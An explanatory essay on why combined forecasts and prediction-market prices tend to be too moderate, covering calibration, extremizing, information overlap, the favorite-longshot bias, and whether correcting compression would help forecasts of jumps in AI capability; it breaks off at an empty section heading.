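# Why combined forecasts are too moderate, and whether that makes them miss jumps in AI capability

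## What do a compressed forecast and a jump in AI capability mean?

An aggregate forecast combines many forecasts into one. Examples include the median of users' probabilities on a forecasting website, the average of survey responses, and the price in a betting market, which many people read as a probability. Aggregates often lie closer to 50%, or to some starting estimate that the forecasters share, than the outcomes justify. This tendency is called compression. The usual remedy is extremizing, which means moving the aggregate further from a chosen center, typically 50%.

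In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared AI forecasts with 18 months of results and concluded that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. One possible explanation is that crowds shrink their forecasts toward the middle and therefore underpredict sudden gains in AI. If so, undoing the shrinkage should correct the forecasts.

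Correcting a forecast for compression can make it miss a jump in AI capability by more. Suppose a crowd gives a dramatic AI result a 10% chance, and the result arrives. The correction would have moved the forecast further from 50%, to something like 4%, which is a worse forecast. Compression might still explain some of the misses, depending on the kind of forecast, the center from which compression is measured, and the kind of gain people failed to foresee.

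### Odds, calibration and scores

If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), so a probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 and 20% to odds of 1/4. The log odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 1.39 for 80%, −1.39 for 20%, and zero for 50%. An event and its opposite have log odds of the same size with opposite signs. The scale also stretches differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log odds, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70.

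Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In a medical example from Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% should have the disease or develop it. Where it rains on 20 days in every 100, someone who forecasts a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet. A better forecaster might say 80% on 20 of the days, with rain on 16 of them, and 5% on the other 80, with rain on 4. Both forecasters are calibrated, but the second is sharper. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define sharpness as how concentrated the forecasts are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. They advise forecasters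 to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

Scoring rules measure both qualities with a single number. The Brier score is the squared error (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better in these versions. A forecast of 80% gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Its logarithmic scores are 0.22 and 1.61. Over the 100 days of weather, the forecaster who always says 20% has an average Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.07 for the sharper colleague. Their average logarithmic scores are 0.50 and 0.26.

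Brier scores are reported on two scales. *Proper Scoring Rules*, an online guide to judging forecasts in energy markets, gives both the formula above and a general one that adds up the squared errors over every possible outcome. For a yes/no event, the general formula gives a score exactly twice as large, so 0.16 in one study can describe the same performance as 0.32 in another.

Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, call a scoring rule proper when forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper. Someone who believes 80% and reports it has an expected Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. Reporting either 60% or 100% raises the expected score to 0.20, so being 20 points too cautious is penalized as much as being 20 points too bold. The logarithmic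 score penalizes false certainty much more heavily, with an infinite penalty for a forecast of 100% when the event doesn't happen. How far a crowd's forecast should move toward 0 or 1 can therefore depend on which rule is used.

### Turning several forecasts into one

If three people give an event probabilities of 1%, 10% and 40%, the mean is 17% and the median is 10%. The geometric mean of odds is 8.3%. To calculate it, we convert each probability to log odds (−4.60, −2.20 and −0.41), average those to get −2.40, and convert the result back to a probability. The right-hand column of the table shows the combined forecasts if the lowest probability is 0.1% instead of 1%.

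| Aggregate | Forecasts of 1%, 10%, 40% | Forecasts of 0.1%, 10%, 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.0% | 16.7% |
| Median | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The mean barely changes and the median stays the same, while the geometric mean of odds falls by half. Whether this sensitivity helps or hurts depends on whether the doubter knows something or is merely rash. The geometric mean of odds gives the most weight to confident forecasts, and for this unlikely event it also produces the lowest number.

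A prediction market combines forecasts by letting people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) gives the example of contracts on the US presidential election that traded near 62 cents on the evening of 5 November 2024, a price that news coverage would often translate into a 62% chance. This translation is partly justified, because a trader who believes the chance is 70% expects to gain 8 cents on each contract bought at 62 cents, and such purchases push the price up until sellers with lower estimates balance them. But the price at which they balance also depends on how much money each trader has and how much risk each will accept. Le cites a 2006 result by Charles Manski that the price need not equal traders' average belief when their preferences differ.

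### The calibration equation

To find out whether a set of forecasts or prices is compressed, researchers gather many of them, record the outcomes, and fit a straight line on the log-odds scale:

logit(true frequency) = a + b · logit(forecast)

The slope, b, measures spread. The forecasts have the right spread when b is 1, are too moderate when it is above 1, and are too bold when it is below 1. The intercept, a, measures a lean toward yes or no. It is the log odds of the true frequency among events forecast at 50%, so those events happen more than half the time if a is positive and less than half the time if a is negative.

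If b = 1.5 and a = 0, events forecast at 70% happen 78% of the time, and events forecast at 10% happen 3.6% of the time. If b = 1 and a = 1, the crowd's forecasts have the right spread but lean toward no, so its 70% should be 86% and its 10% should be 23%. Both faults call for raising the forecasts of likely events, but for unlikely events the first calls for lowering the forecasts and the second for raising them. People who speak loosely of "underconfident" crowds can easily confuse the two.

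The faults can also occur together. With b = 1.5 and a = 1.1, a forecast of 10% needs no correction because the two adjustments cancel, but one of 70% should be raised to 91%. Le therefore reads a slope above 1 as compression toward 50% only when the intercept is close to zero. In general, the forecast that needs no correction has log odds of −a/(b − 1), and the others should move away from it.

Satopää and Ungar (2015) show why the center matters in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, again using rain. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen some sign of rain. Combining their evidence should move the estimate further above 20%, but someone who extremizes from 50% by habit would lower it. With a slope of 1.5, centering the correction on 20% raises the 30% forecast to 36%, while centering it on 50% lowers the forecast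 to 22%.

The same line can also correct forecasts. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) uses it, under the name "linear log odds", to shift and scale a forecaster's probabilities. But Van Calster and colleagues warn that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee good calibration at every level of risk. Miscalibration is most likely to go unnoticed at the ends of the scale. Le, for instance, leaves out trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents, because at those prices a tiny change in price makes a large difference in log odds. This is a sensible way to get a stable slope, but the slope is then weak evidence about the calibration of a crowd's 1% or 2% forecasts.

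### Meanings of "extreme"

In arguments about crowds and AI, it is easy to confuse three senses of the word "extreme". Suppose five forecasters estimate the chance that some AI model will score above 90% on a hard test by the end of next year. Four say 3% and one says 40%. The four forecasts of 3% are extreme in the sense that gives extremizing its name, because they are probabilities near 0 or 1. The 40% forecast is extreme in a second sense, because it is far from the others, even though it is the closest of the five to even odds. A score above 90% is extreme in a third sense, because it is a high value of the thing being measured, however likely anyone thinks it is.

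Extremizing pushes a forecast away from 50%. This group's forecast is below 50%, so extremizing moves it toward 0, further from the outlier's forecast and from the high score. Someone who hears that crowds should be "more extreme" may instead think the outlier should get more weight or the predicted score should be higher. Those are different corrections, and each needs its own evidence.

The word is even harder to apply when people forecast a quantity, such as an AI test score or next year's economic growth, instead of a yes/no event. Satopää and Ungar point out that these quantities have no obvious equivalent of 0 and 1, the probabilities that express the most confidence. They instead define extremizing as moving a forecast away from the least confident one, which is the quantity's long-run average. That average is reasonably stable for growth or rainfall, but AI test scores keep rising,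 so deciding what average to use for them takes judgment.

### What counts as a jump

A jump is a gain that takes AI capability far above the level the earlier trend implied for that date. The research group AI Impacts calls this a discontinuity, and its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years earlier the progress came than the trend implied.

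AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity as the years of progress it represents at the old rate, minus the years that actually passed. In its invented example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain represents 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the method subtracts elapsed time, it counts no jump if nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives at once. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years and moderate if it is 10 to 100, and reserves the word "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend. Few AI tests have existed for even ten years, so these cutoffs transfer poorly to them, though the same calculation works in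 months.

Whether a result counts as early depends on which trend one extends. Suppose a score goes from 10 to 20 in one year and to 40 in the next. The score of 40 is a year early for someone who expected another 10 points each year, but on time for someone who expected the score to keep doubling. Todd admits to a mistake of this type. He failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size on a logarithmic curve as one from 10% to 20%.

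Test scores can also mislead because they cannot pass 100%. They tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then level off, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that some forecasters reasoned explicitly from the "steep part of the s-curve". If the odds of a correct answer triple every six months, a score that starts at 2% goes to 6%, 16%, 36%, 62% and 83%. The biggest step, about 27 points, comes in the middle, even though the odds grow at the same rate throughout.

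Fast progress is therefore different from a jump. The forum post *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* distinguishes between a break with the previous curve, the steepness of the curve, and the elapsed time. A curve that stays steep has no break, even if progress along it transforms a field quickly. The distinction is less clear when a trend steepens, because the first point on the new path looks like a jump from the old one. As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts keeps the old trend after one surprise and generally starts a new one after two in a row.

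Crossing a threshold is different from a jump in capability, because gradual progress can also cross one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of boats that improve gradually until, one day, they can reach the next island. It also excludes first-ever events, because any count that goes from zero to one represents infinitely many years of progress by AI Impacts' measure. Many forecasting questions about AI concern first-ever events, such as a first medal or a first proof.

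AI can cross a threshold with only a small gain in score, as happened at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for pre-university students. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that the company's systems earned 28 of 42 points that year, when gold required 29. A year later, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported 35 points. The answer to "Has AI reached gold?" changed from no to yes on a gain of seven points, the value of one problem. Two scores are too few to establish a trend and then test for a break in it. They also leave out some of what improved. In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into formal language and some solutions took up to three days, while the 2025 system worked from the ordinary text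 within the contest's 4.5 hours. A measure of speed might therefore show a jump even if the scores do not.

Suppose gold requires 29 points, and a forecaster extends the past trend to predict 28 next year, with a standard deviation of 4. Assuming a normal distribution, the chance of gold is about 40%. If the trend points to 20 instead, with the same standard deviation, the chance is about 1%. Gold would be ordinary progress past the threshold in the first case, but a large departure from the trend in the second. A list of resolved questions would show "yes" for both, so identifying a jump requires the scores as well as the yes-or-no result.

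## Why does averaging probabilities pull them toward the middle?

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons why averaging pulls probabilities toward the middle. First, random errors near the ends of the probability scale push the average inward, because there is more room to err toward 50% than away from it. Second, each forecaster usually has only part of the available evidence, and so is rightly more cautious than someone with all of it would be. Averaging these cautious forecasts gives another cautious forecast, even if the combined evidence would justify much more confidence.

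### Random error near 0% and 100%

Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of 98%. A careless forecaster can report a number 30 points too low, but nobody can report one more than 2 points too high. The errors therefore don't cancel, and the average tends to fall below 98%. Errors can cancel near the middle of the scale because there is room on both sides.

Errors can pull the average toward 50% even if nobody forecasts 0% or 100%. Suppose three people see the same evidence, which supports a forecast of 95%. One reports 95%, and the other two misjudge the evidence by 1.5 units of log odds in opposite directions, so they report 98.8% and 80.9%. The high forecast is off by about 4 points and the low one by about 14, so the mean falls to 91.6%. If the evidence had supported 50%, the same errors would have produced reports of 81.8% and 18.2%, and the mean would have stayed at 50%. If it had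 supported 5%, the mean would have risen to 8.4%.

In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (1994), published twenty years before Baron and colleagues' paper, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu used random error to explain why one line of research on individual judgment generally found people underconfident and another generally found them overconfident. They reanalyzed three studies and got both results from the same data, depending on the method of analysis. They then reproduced both effects with a model in which people form true judgments but report them with random error.

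Suppose a forecaster's true judgments are perfectly calibrated and are equally often 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Each report is 20 points too high or too low, with equal chance, except that it stops at 0% or 100%. Whenever the forecaster reports 90%, the true judgment was 70%, so only 70% of those events happen and the forecaster looks overconfident. When the true judgment is 90%, half of the reports are 70% and half are 100%. These reports average 85%, but 90% of the events happen, so the same forecaster looks underconfident.

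A crowd's average resembles the second calculation, because it starts with one event and averages the reports about it. A crowd can therefore be underconfident even when each member is overconfident.

Some of the compression may exist before any averaging. *Cognitive uncertainty* describes it in choices between gambles, experiments on belief updating, and surveys of expectations about matters such as stock returns and inflation. People generally overestimate the probability of unlikely events and underestimate that of likely ones. If everyone in a crowd does this, their average will also be too moderate. But Erev and colleagues found that random error alone can make individual judgments look too moderate when researchers compare them with the true probabilities, which makes the cause harder to identify.

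### Evidence spread across several people

Averaging can pull probabilities toward the middle even if no forecaster makes an error. Suppose two forecasters both start by giving an event a 50% chance. Each then finds a piece of evidence, independent of the other's, and raises the estimate to 70%. The mean of their forecasts is 70%.

Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would give a higher probability. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. The prior odds here are 1, and a forecast of 70% corresponds to odds of 2.33, so each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2.33. Together they give odds of 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, or a probability of 84.5%. We can multiply the ratios because the two pieces of evidence are independent,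 meaning that once the outcome is known, one doesn't help predict the other.

Each forecaster was right to say 70%, because each had one piece of evidence and gave it the right weight. But their average is also 70%, which doesn't reflect that they had two pieces of evidence between them.

In a large crowd, the average can be much more moderate than the combined evidence justifies. Suppose 100 forecasters each receive an independent clue that points the right way 70% of the time, again with a prior of 50%. If the event is going to happen, about 70 of them will say 70% and about 30 will say 30%, so the mean will be about 58%. Under Bayes' rule, the 30 unfavorable clues cancel 30 of the favorable ones, and each of the remaining 40 multiplies the odds by 2.33, giving odds of more than 500 trillion to one. Real crowds don't have 100 independent clues about one event, so a 58% average doesn't justify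 near certainty. How far to move an average depends on how much separate evidence lies behind it.

The right correction also depends on the prior, as in the earlier rain example. If the two forecasters who said 70% had started from 20%, each would have found strong evidence for the event, and the combined probability would be 95.6%. If they had started from 80%, each would have found evidence against it, and the combined probability would be 57.6%, so the right correction would move the average of 70% toward 50%.

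The two causes can therefore work against each other. Random error pulls an average toward 50%, while partial evidence keeps it near the prior. If an event has a prior of 20% and all the evidence together would justify 40%, partial evidence holds the average below 40% and random error pushes it up. If all the evidence would instead justify 5%, both causes make the average too high.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

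The two forecasts of 70% illustrate a general theorem. In *Combining probability forecasts* (2010), Ranjan and Gneiting proved that a weighted average is never calibrated if it gives weight to at least two different calibrated forecasts. The average also lacks sharpness. In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää credits Dawid and colleagues with an earlier result for two forecasters, published in 1995.

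As an example of the theorem, suppose the two forecasters with independent evidence answer 1,000 questions, each with a prior of 50%. Each forecaster says 70% on half the questions and 30% on the other half.

| Forecasts | Questions | Average forecast | Events that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 70% | 290 | 70% | 245 (84.5%) |
| One 70%, one 30% | 420 | 50% | 210 (50%) |
| Both 30% | 290 | 30% | 45 (15.5%) |

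Each forecaster is calibrated. The first, for example, gives 500 events a 70% chance, and 350 of them happen. Their average isn't calibrated, because events with an average forecast of 70% happen 84.5% of the time. In the calibration equation, the average has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 2.

The proof relies on how closely forecasts vary with outcomes. Let Y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be a calibrated forecast. Among events with forecast p, a fraction p happen, so the mean of pY equals the mean of p². The mean of p also equals the mean of Y. Together these give

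Cov(p, Y) = Var(p)

where Var is the variance and Cov the covariance. If we fit a straight line that predicts Y from p, its slope is Cov(p, Y)/Var(p), which is 1 for any calibrated forecast.

Now let m be the average of two calibrated forecasts, p₁ and p₂. Its covariance with Y is the average of their two variances. Its own variance is smaller:

Var(m) = Cov(m, Y) − Var(p₁ − p₂)/4

The last term is positive whenever the forecasters sometimes disagree. The slope for the average is then above 1, so the average cannot be calibrated, and outcomes vary more strongly with it than they should. In the example, the covariance is 0.04 and the variance is 0.0232, for a slope of 1.72. An average forecast 20 points above 50% should therefore be 34.5 points above it. (This slope is for probabilities, and the slope of 2 given earlier is for log odds.)

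The formula also shows why disagreement matters. If the forecasters always gave the same number, the last term would be zero and their average would be as well calibrated as they are. The more they differ, the more variance averaging removes. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) similarly finds that averages of forecast probabilities tend toward underconfidence as the crowd becomes more diverse.

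However, averaging calibrated forecasts doesn't make a crowd expect too few events. In the table, the average forecasts add up to 500 events, and 500 happen. This holds in general because each calibrated forecaster's probabilities add up to the right number of events, so any weighted average of them does too. If a crowd's forecasts are too low across a whole set of questions, the theorem cannot explain it, and at least some of the individual forecasts must have been too low as well.

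The theorem also assumes that the individual forecasters are calibrated, and real ones may not be. Suppose the two forecasters in the table exaggerate, saying 84.5% when they should say 70%, and 15.5% when they should say 30%. Each is now overconfident, but their average is perfectly calibrated. It is 84.5% when both find favorable evidence, 50% when they disagree, and 15.5% when both find unfavorable evidence. Data are therefore needed to determine whether a real crowd's average needs correcting.

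### How overlapping evidence changes the correction

So far the forecasters have had separate evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) shows how much the best combined forecast can change when they share evidence. Someone picks at random between a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a flip of the chosen coin come up heads, and each correctly puts the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. The best combined forecast is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips. Their individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them alone which combined forecast is right.

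Satopää and colleagues built a model of the cases in between. It treats the information about an event as a pool of small pieces, some favorable and some unfavorable, whose total follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The event happens if the total is positive, so its prior probability is 50%. Each forecaster uses some fraction δ of the pool, knows only the sum X of those pieces, and works out the chance that the full total is positive:

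p = Φ(X/√(1 − δ))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and 1 − δ is the variance of the information the forecaster doesn't use. A forecaster with no information (δ = 0) always says 50%. When δ is one half, the forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. As δ approaches 1, the forecasts approach 100% for events that happen and 0% for events that don't.

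The overlap is in the evidence people use, which can differ even if they have read the same things. After a campaign speech, one forecaster may concentrate on what the candidate said and another on how the audience reacted. The first cause of compression assumes instead that forecasts differ only because people make small mistakes with the same evidence, in which case averaging helps by canceling the mistakes. When people use different evidence, the combined forecast needs to add that evidence together.

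In the simplest version of the model, N forecasters each use the same amount of information, and any two of them share a fraction λ of what each uses. To combine their forecasts, we convert each probability p to Φ⁻¹(p), a scale similar to log odds, and take the average. We then multiply the average by

γ√(1 − δ)/√(1 − γδ), where γ = N/(1 + (N − 1)λ)

and convert back to a probability. The quantity γ works like an effective number of independent forecasters. It equals N when nobody shares any information and 1 when everyone uses the same information.

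The table applies the formula to five forecasters who each use 10% of the information in the pool, and who all say 60%.

| Share of information that any two have in common | Multiplier | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7 | 96% |
| 25% | 2.7 | 76% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 67% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 63% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 60% |

When forecasters share no information, the model adds up their evidence and produces a forecast far more extreme than any single one, but when they share all of it, the right answer is the forecast they already gave. Even modest sharing removes much of the correction and limits the value of a larger crowd. If any two forecasters share half of their information and everyone says 60%, the combined forecast should be only 70% for 100 people, compared with 67% for five.

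Satopää and Ungar found a similar contrast in simulated forecasts of quantities. The best correction moved the weighted average of five forecasts to about 5 times its original distance from the long-run mean when the forecasters had no information in common, but only 1.3 times when their information overlapped heavily.

According to Satopää and colleagues, an average forecast should need more extremizing when the forecasters are more numerous and diverse, and less when they collaborate or share sources. They use the model to explain a result from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people to forecast world events. Each year the project selected its most accurate 1% as superforecasters, and a superforecaster team's average forecast often needed little or no extremizing. Superforecasters are well informed and work in groups, so each member's forecast already reflects most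 of what the team knows.

Both parts of this explanation are needed. In the model, if people have more information but the fraction that overlaps stays the same, their average forecast needs more extremizing, because the group as a whole knows more. Being well informed reduces the need for extremizing only if each member knows little that the others don't.

In this model, extremizing is also only right on average. In any one case, the evidence that the forecasters didn't share may point the other way, and a more extreme forecast would then be worse. Satopää and colleagues prove that, for forecasters who differ in how much they know, some extremizing is appropriate more than half the time. This is a much stronger reason to expect slight extremizing to help over many questions than to extremize heavily on one.

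The formula also requires estimates of δ and λ, which the model derives from the forecasts themselves. Better-informed people tend to give forecasts further from 50%, and people with the same information tend to give similar ones. But forecasts on a single question may reveal little. In the coin example, two forecasts of 2/3 can come from one flip or two. The version of the model with a 50% prior also fits poorly when everyone considered an event unlikely from the start. Satopää and colleagues chose that prior for simplicity and left other priors to later work.

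### What the median and the log odds correct

Baron and colleagues point out that random error near the ends of the scale doesn't distort the median. If as many people err upward as downward, the middle forecast stays the same, even if the errors in one direction are larger in percentage points. They say the mean of the log odds arguably avoids the distortion as well. But neither the median nor the mean log odds removes the compression that comes from partial evidence. The table compares the three forecasters who misjudged the same evidence with the two who had separate evidence.

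| Aggregate | Same evidence, with errors: 80.9%, 95%, 98.8% | Separate evidence, no errors: 70%, 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 91.6% | 70% |
| Median | 95% | 70% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 95% | 70% |
| Correct forecast | 95% | 84.5% |

The geometric mean of odds, which averages the log odds, does well in the first case because the errors were equal on the log-odds scale. If the errors are equal in percentage points instead, it can overshoot. Suppose the evidence supports 90% and two people report 82% and 98%. The mean of their reports is 90%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 93.7%.

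When forecasters have separate evidence, choosing a different kind of average doesn't help. Satopää gives the example of two doctors assessing the same patient, one using only a scan and the other only a blood test. Each gives a 90% chance that the patient is healthy. Someone who saw both results would be more than 90% confident, but means, medians and trimmed averages all lie between the lowest and highest forecasts, so they all give 90%. He proves that if each forecaster has a finite amount of information, an aggregate that stays strictly inside the range of forecasts whenever forecasters disagree cannot make full use of calibrated forecasts.

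Because only the second cause compresses the median, Baron and colleagues suggest that the median could in principle help to tell the two causes apart. If a crowd's mean is compressed but its median isn't, random error is a likely cause. If the median is compressed too, partial evidence may be responsible. But a gap between the mean and the median doesn't prove that there was random error. In the crowd of 100 with independent clues, nobody made an error, yet the median is 70% and the mean is 58% because some of the clues were misleading.

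A more direct approach is to control why the forecasts differ. *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) reports two studies that test a theory about this. The theory predicts that an average of estimates that differ only by independent errors may be well calibrated. An average of estimates that are independent once the outcome is known should be highly diagnostic, meaning that it separates events that happen from those that don't. As the crowd of 100 shows, such an average can still be badly compressed. Its 58% would almost always mean yes and its 42% would almost always mean no, but taken at face value, both are close to a coin toss.

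## Are betting and prediction markets compressed too?

Market prices are often too close to 50%, particularly when the outcome is more than a month away. But the effect varies widely between subjects, and in some markets it disappears or reverses. Many markets also price yes too high, which needs a different correction. The causes can differ from those in the previous section because a market price also depends on how much each person bets and how long they must wait to be paid.

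### The favorite-longshot bias

Bettors at American racetracks collectively set the odds. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) describes how the track pools the bets on a race, takes a cut, and divides the rest among those who backed the winner. Ignoring the cut, if a tenth of the money is on one horse, a winning $1 bet pays $10, so the horse's backers break even if it wins 10% of the time.

Griffith's 1949 paper *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* used betting odds to study how people judge probability. It took the odds as a measure of bettors' "psychological probability" and the percentage of winners among horses with similar odds as the true probability. Later researchers trace the discovery of the favorite-longshot bias to this study. The bias is that bettors put too much money on longshots, which win less often than their odds imply, and too little on favorites, which win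 more often.

The same bias can occur in prediction markets, where it appears as a calibration slope above 1 with an intercept near 0. Suppose contracts that cost 5 cents pay out only 3% of the time. Their buyers lose 40% of their money on average. The opposite contracts cost 95 cents and pay out 97% of the time, so their buyers gain about 2%. Both prices are wrong by 2 percentage points, but the 40% loss on the longshot can make the bias seem much larger in studies that report returns than in studies that report probabilities.

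### Taste for risk or misjudged chances

One explanation is that some bettors enjoy risk. They may know that a horse has only a 2% chance and still accept a poor average return for the possibility of a large win. Another is that they overestimate small chances, for example by mistaking 2% for 4%. Either could make longshots too expensive, so it is hard to tell from simple bets on the winner which explanation is right.

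Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, tested whether the models that explain simple bets could also explain compound bets, such as the exacta, in which the bettor must name the first two horses in order. Suppose an exacta and a simple bet each have a 1% chance of winning. Bettors who know this and just enjoy risk should value the two equally, but bettors who misjudge each part of the exacta separately may not. Snowberg and Wolfers found that the evidence favored misjudged probabilities over a love of risk.

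The evidence from Polymarket, a large online prediction market, is less clear. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) tracked individual accounts through 588 million trades. If a taste for risk sustained the bias, habitual buyers of longshots should bear much of the loss. The 10% of accounts that bought longshots most habitually made 27% of the next month's purchases below 10 cents. But they lost 22% on those purchases, almost the same as the 20% that other buyers lost.

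Misjudgment didn't fit perfectly either. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe expected it to cause the largest errors at the ends of the scale, but they found the largest ones nearer the middle. Contracts priced just above 35 cents paid out about 6 points less often than their prices implied, and those just above 60 cents about 7 points more often. Below 10 cents the error never exceeded about half a point. Small errors at the ends are weaker evidence against misjudgment than they seem, because compression on the log-odds scale also produces them when measured in points. With a slope of 1.32, a price of 35 cents is 4 points too high and a price of 1 cent is less than 1 point too high. The errors below 10 cents also changed direction from one price to the next, which is harder to reconcile with misjudgment.

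*The Favorite Longshot Midas* argues that racetracks mislead uninformed bettors about the horses' chances and profit from the cut they take when better-informed people bet against those bettors. On this account, neither of the explanations above is needed for racetracks.

### How disagreement between traders affects the price

A price can be too moderate even if traders' average belief is correct and none of them enjoys risk. This follows from Charles Manski's 2006 model, which *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) summarizes. In the model, traders care only about expected profit, and each puts all their money on the side that looks better. A further assumption is that they have equal budgets.

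Let π be the price of a yes contract in dollars, so a no contract costs 1 − π. Let S be the share of traders who think the event's probability is above π. A trader with $1 can buy 1/π yes contracts or 1/(1 − π) no contracts. Each yes contract needs a matching no contract, so the market balances when

S/π = (1 − S)/(1 − π)

This simplifies to S = π. The price equals the share of traders whose belief exceeds the price.

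Suppose traders' beliefs are spread evenly between 60% and 100%. The share of traders whose belief is above a price π is (1 − π)/0.4, which equals π when π is 0.714. The contract therefore costs 71 cents, although the mean belief is 80%. A contract that pays if the event doesn't happen costs only 29 cents, so the 29% of traders who buy these contracts can take the other side of everyone else's bets. If beliefs are instead spread evenly between 0% and 40%, the price is 29 cents, although the mean belief is 20%.

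Wider disagreement causes more compression. If beliefs are spread evenly over a range of width w, the price is 1/(1 + w) times as far from 50% as the mean belief. With a mean belief of 80%, the price is 71% if the range is 40 points wide (w = 0.4) and 77% if it is 10 points wide.

But Manski's rule doesn't always produce compression. If 70% of traders put the probability at 71% and the other 30% put it at 10%, the price is 70 cents, while the mean belief is only 53%. In general, a price of π is compatible with any mean belief from π² to 2π − π², which is 49% to 91% for a price of 70 cents. We can't tell from the price alone which way to correct it.

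Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that the result depends on people betting everything they have. They considered traders who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, and who therefore bet more cautiously. A trader with wealth W who gives the event a probability q then buys

W(q − π)/(π(1 − π))

yes contracts, or the corresponding number of no contracts if the answer is negative. With $100 and a belief of 80%, this trader would spend about $30 at a price of 71 cents. The market balances when these purchases add up to zero. If everyone has the same wealth, this happens when the price equals the mean belief, so the two groups in the earlier examples would set prices of 80 and 20 cents. If wealth differs, richer traders' beliefs count for more.

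Real traders may follow neither rule. The typical stake on Kalshi, a federally licensed US exchange, is small, so Bürgi and colleagues doubt that people there choose their stakes as logarithmic utility requires. They also cite He and Treich's result that the price does not match the mean belief under other utility functions of the same family. If everyone bought one contract, the price would be the median belief, because half the traders would have to be on each side.

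Even a price that equals the mean belief can be compressed, since the mean belief may itself be too moderate when traders have separate evidence. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen modeled this problem for racetrack betting, as Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe describe. Suppose two horses start with equal chances and each bettor has an independent clue that is right 70% of the time, as in the earlier example of 100 forecasters. If seven of ten bettors back one horse with equal stakes, the odds imply a 70% chance that it wins, but Bayes' rule gives 97%. If 70 of 100 bettors backed it, the evidence would be far stronger, but the odds would be the same because they depend on the share of money on each horse and not on the number of independent judgments behind it.

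This model predicts a stronger bias where more people bet, but the evidence is mixed. On Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshot buyers lost 29% in the quarter of markets with the most previous trading and only 4% to 7% in the others. On Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues found the strongest bias in the least-traded fifth of contracts, and little difference among the rest.

### Waiting for a distant payoff

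Lionel Page and Robert Clemen proposed an explanation based on how long traders must wait to be paid. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents but the event has only a 2% chance. A trader can buy the "no" contract for 95 cents and receive 98 cents on average, a gain of about 3%. That is excellent if the contract pays out next week, but it may not be worth waiting a year for, so traders may leave the price alone.

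A long wait for the payout does much less to deter traders from correcting an underpriced longshot. If a contract costs 2 cents and the event has a 5% chance, a buyer ties up only 2 cents and expects to get back 5. So distant payoffs should leave longshots overpriced more often than underpriced, and favorites the reverse.

According to Bürgi and colleagues, Page and Clemen found this pattern on the Intrade exchange, but only in prices from well over ten days before a market closed. Near closing, prices didn't differ significantly from the frequency of wins.

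Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested whether longshots are overpriced because sellers must set aside cash. Polymarket reduces that amount for some groups of contracts, which should make overpriced longshots easier to correct. Yet buyers of longshots lost more in those groups, 26% compared with 10% elsewhere when each dollar spent counts equally. Those groups covered different events from the other contracts, so this doesn't show that the rule increased the losses, but it suggests that the need for cash doesn't fully explain the overpricing.

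### Returns on Kalshi

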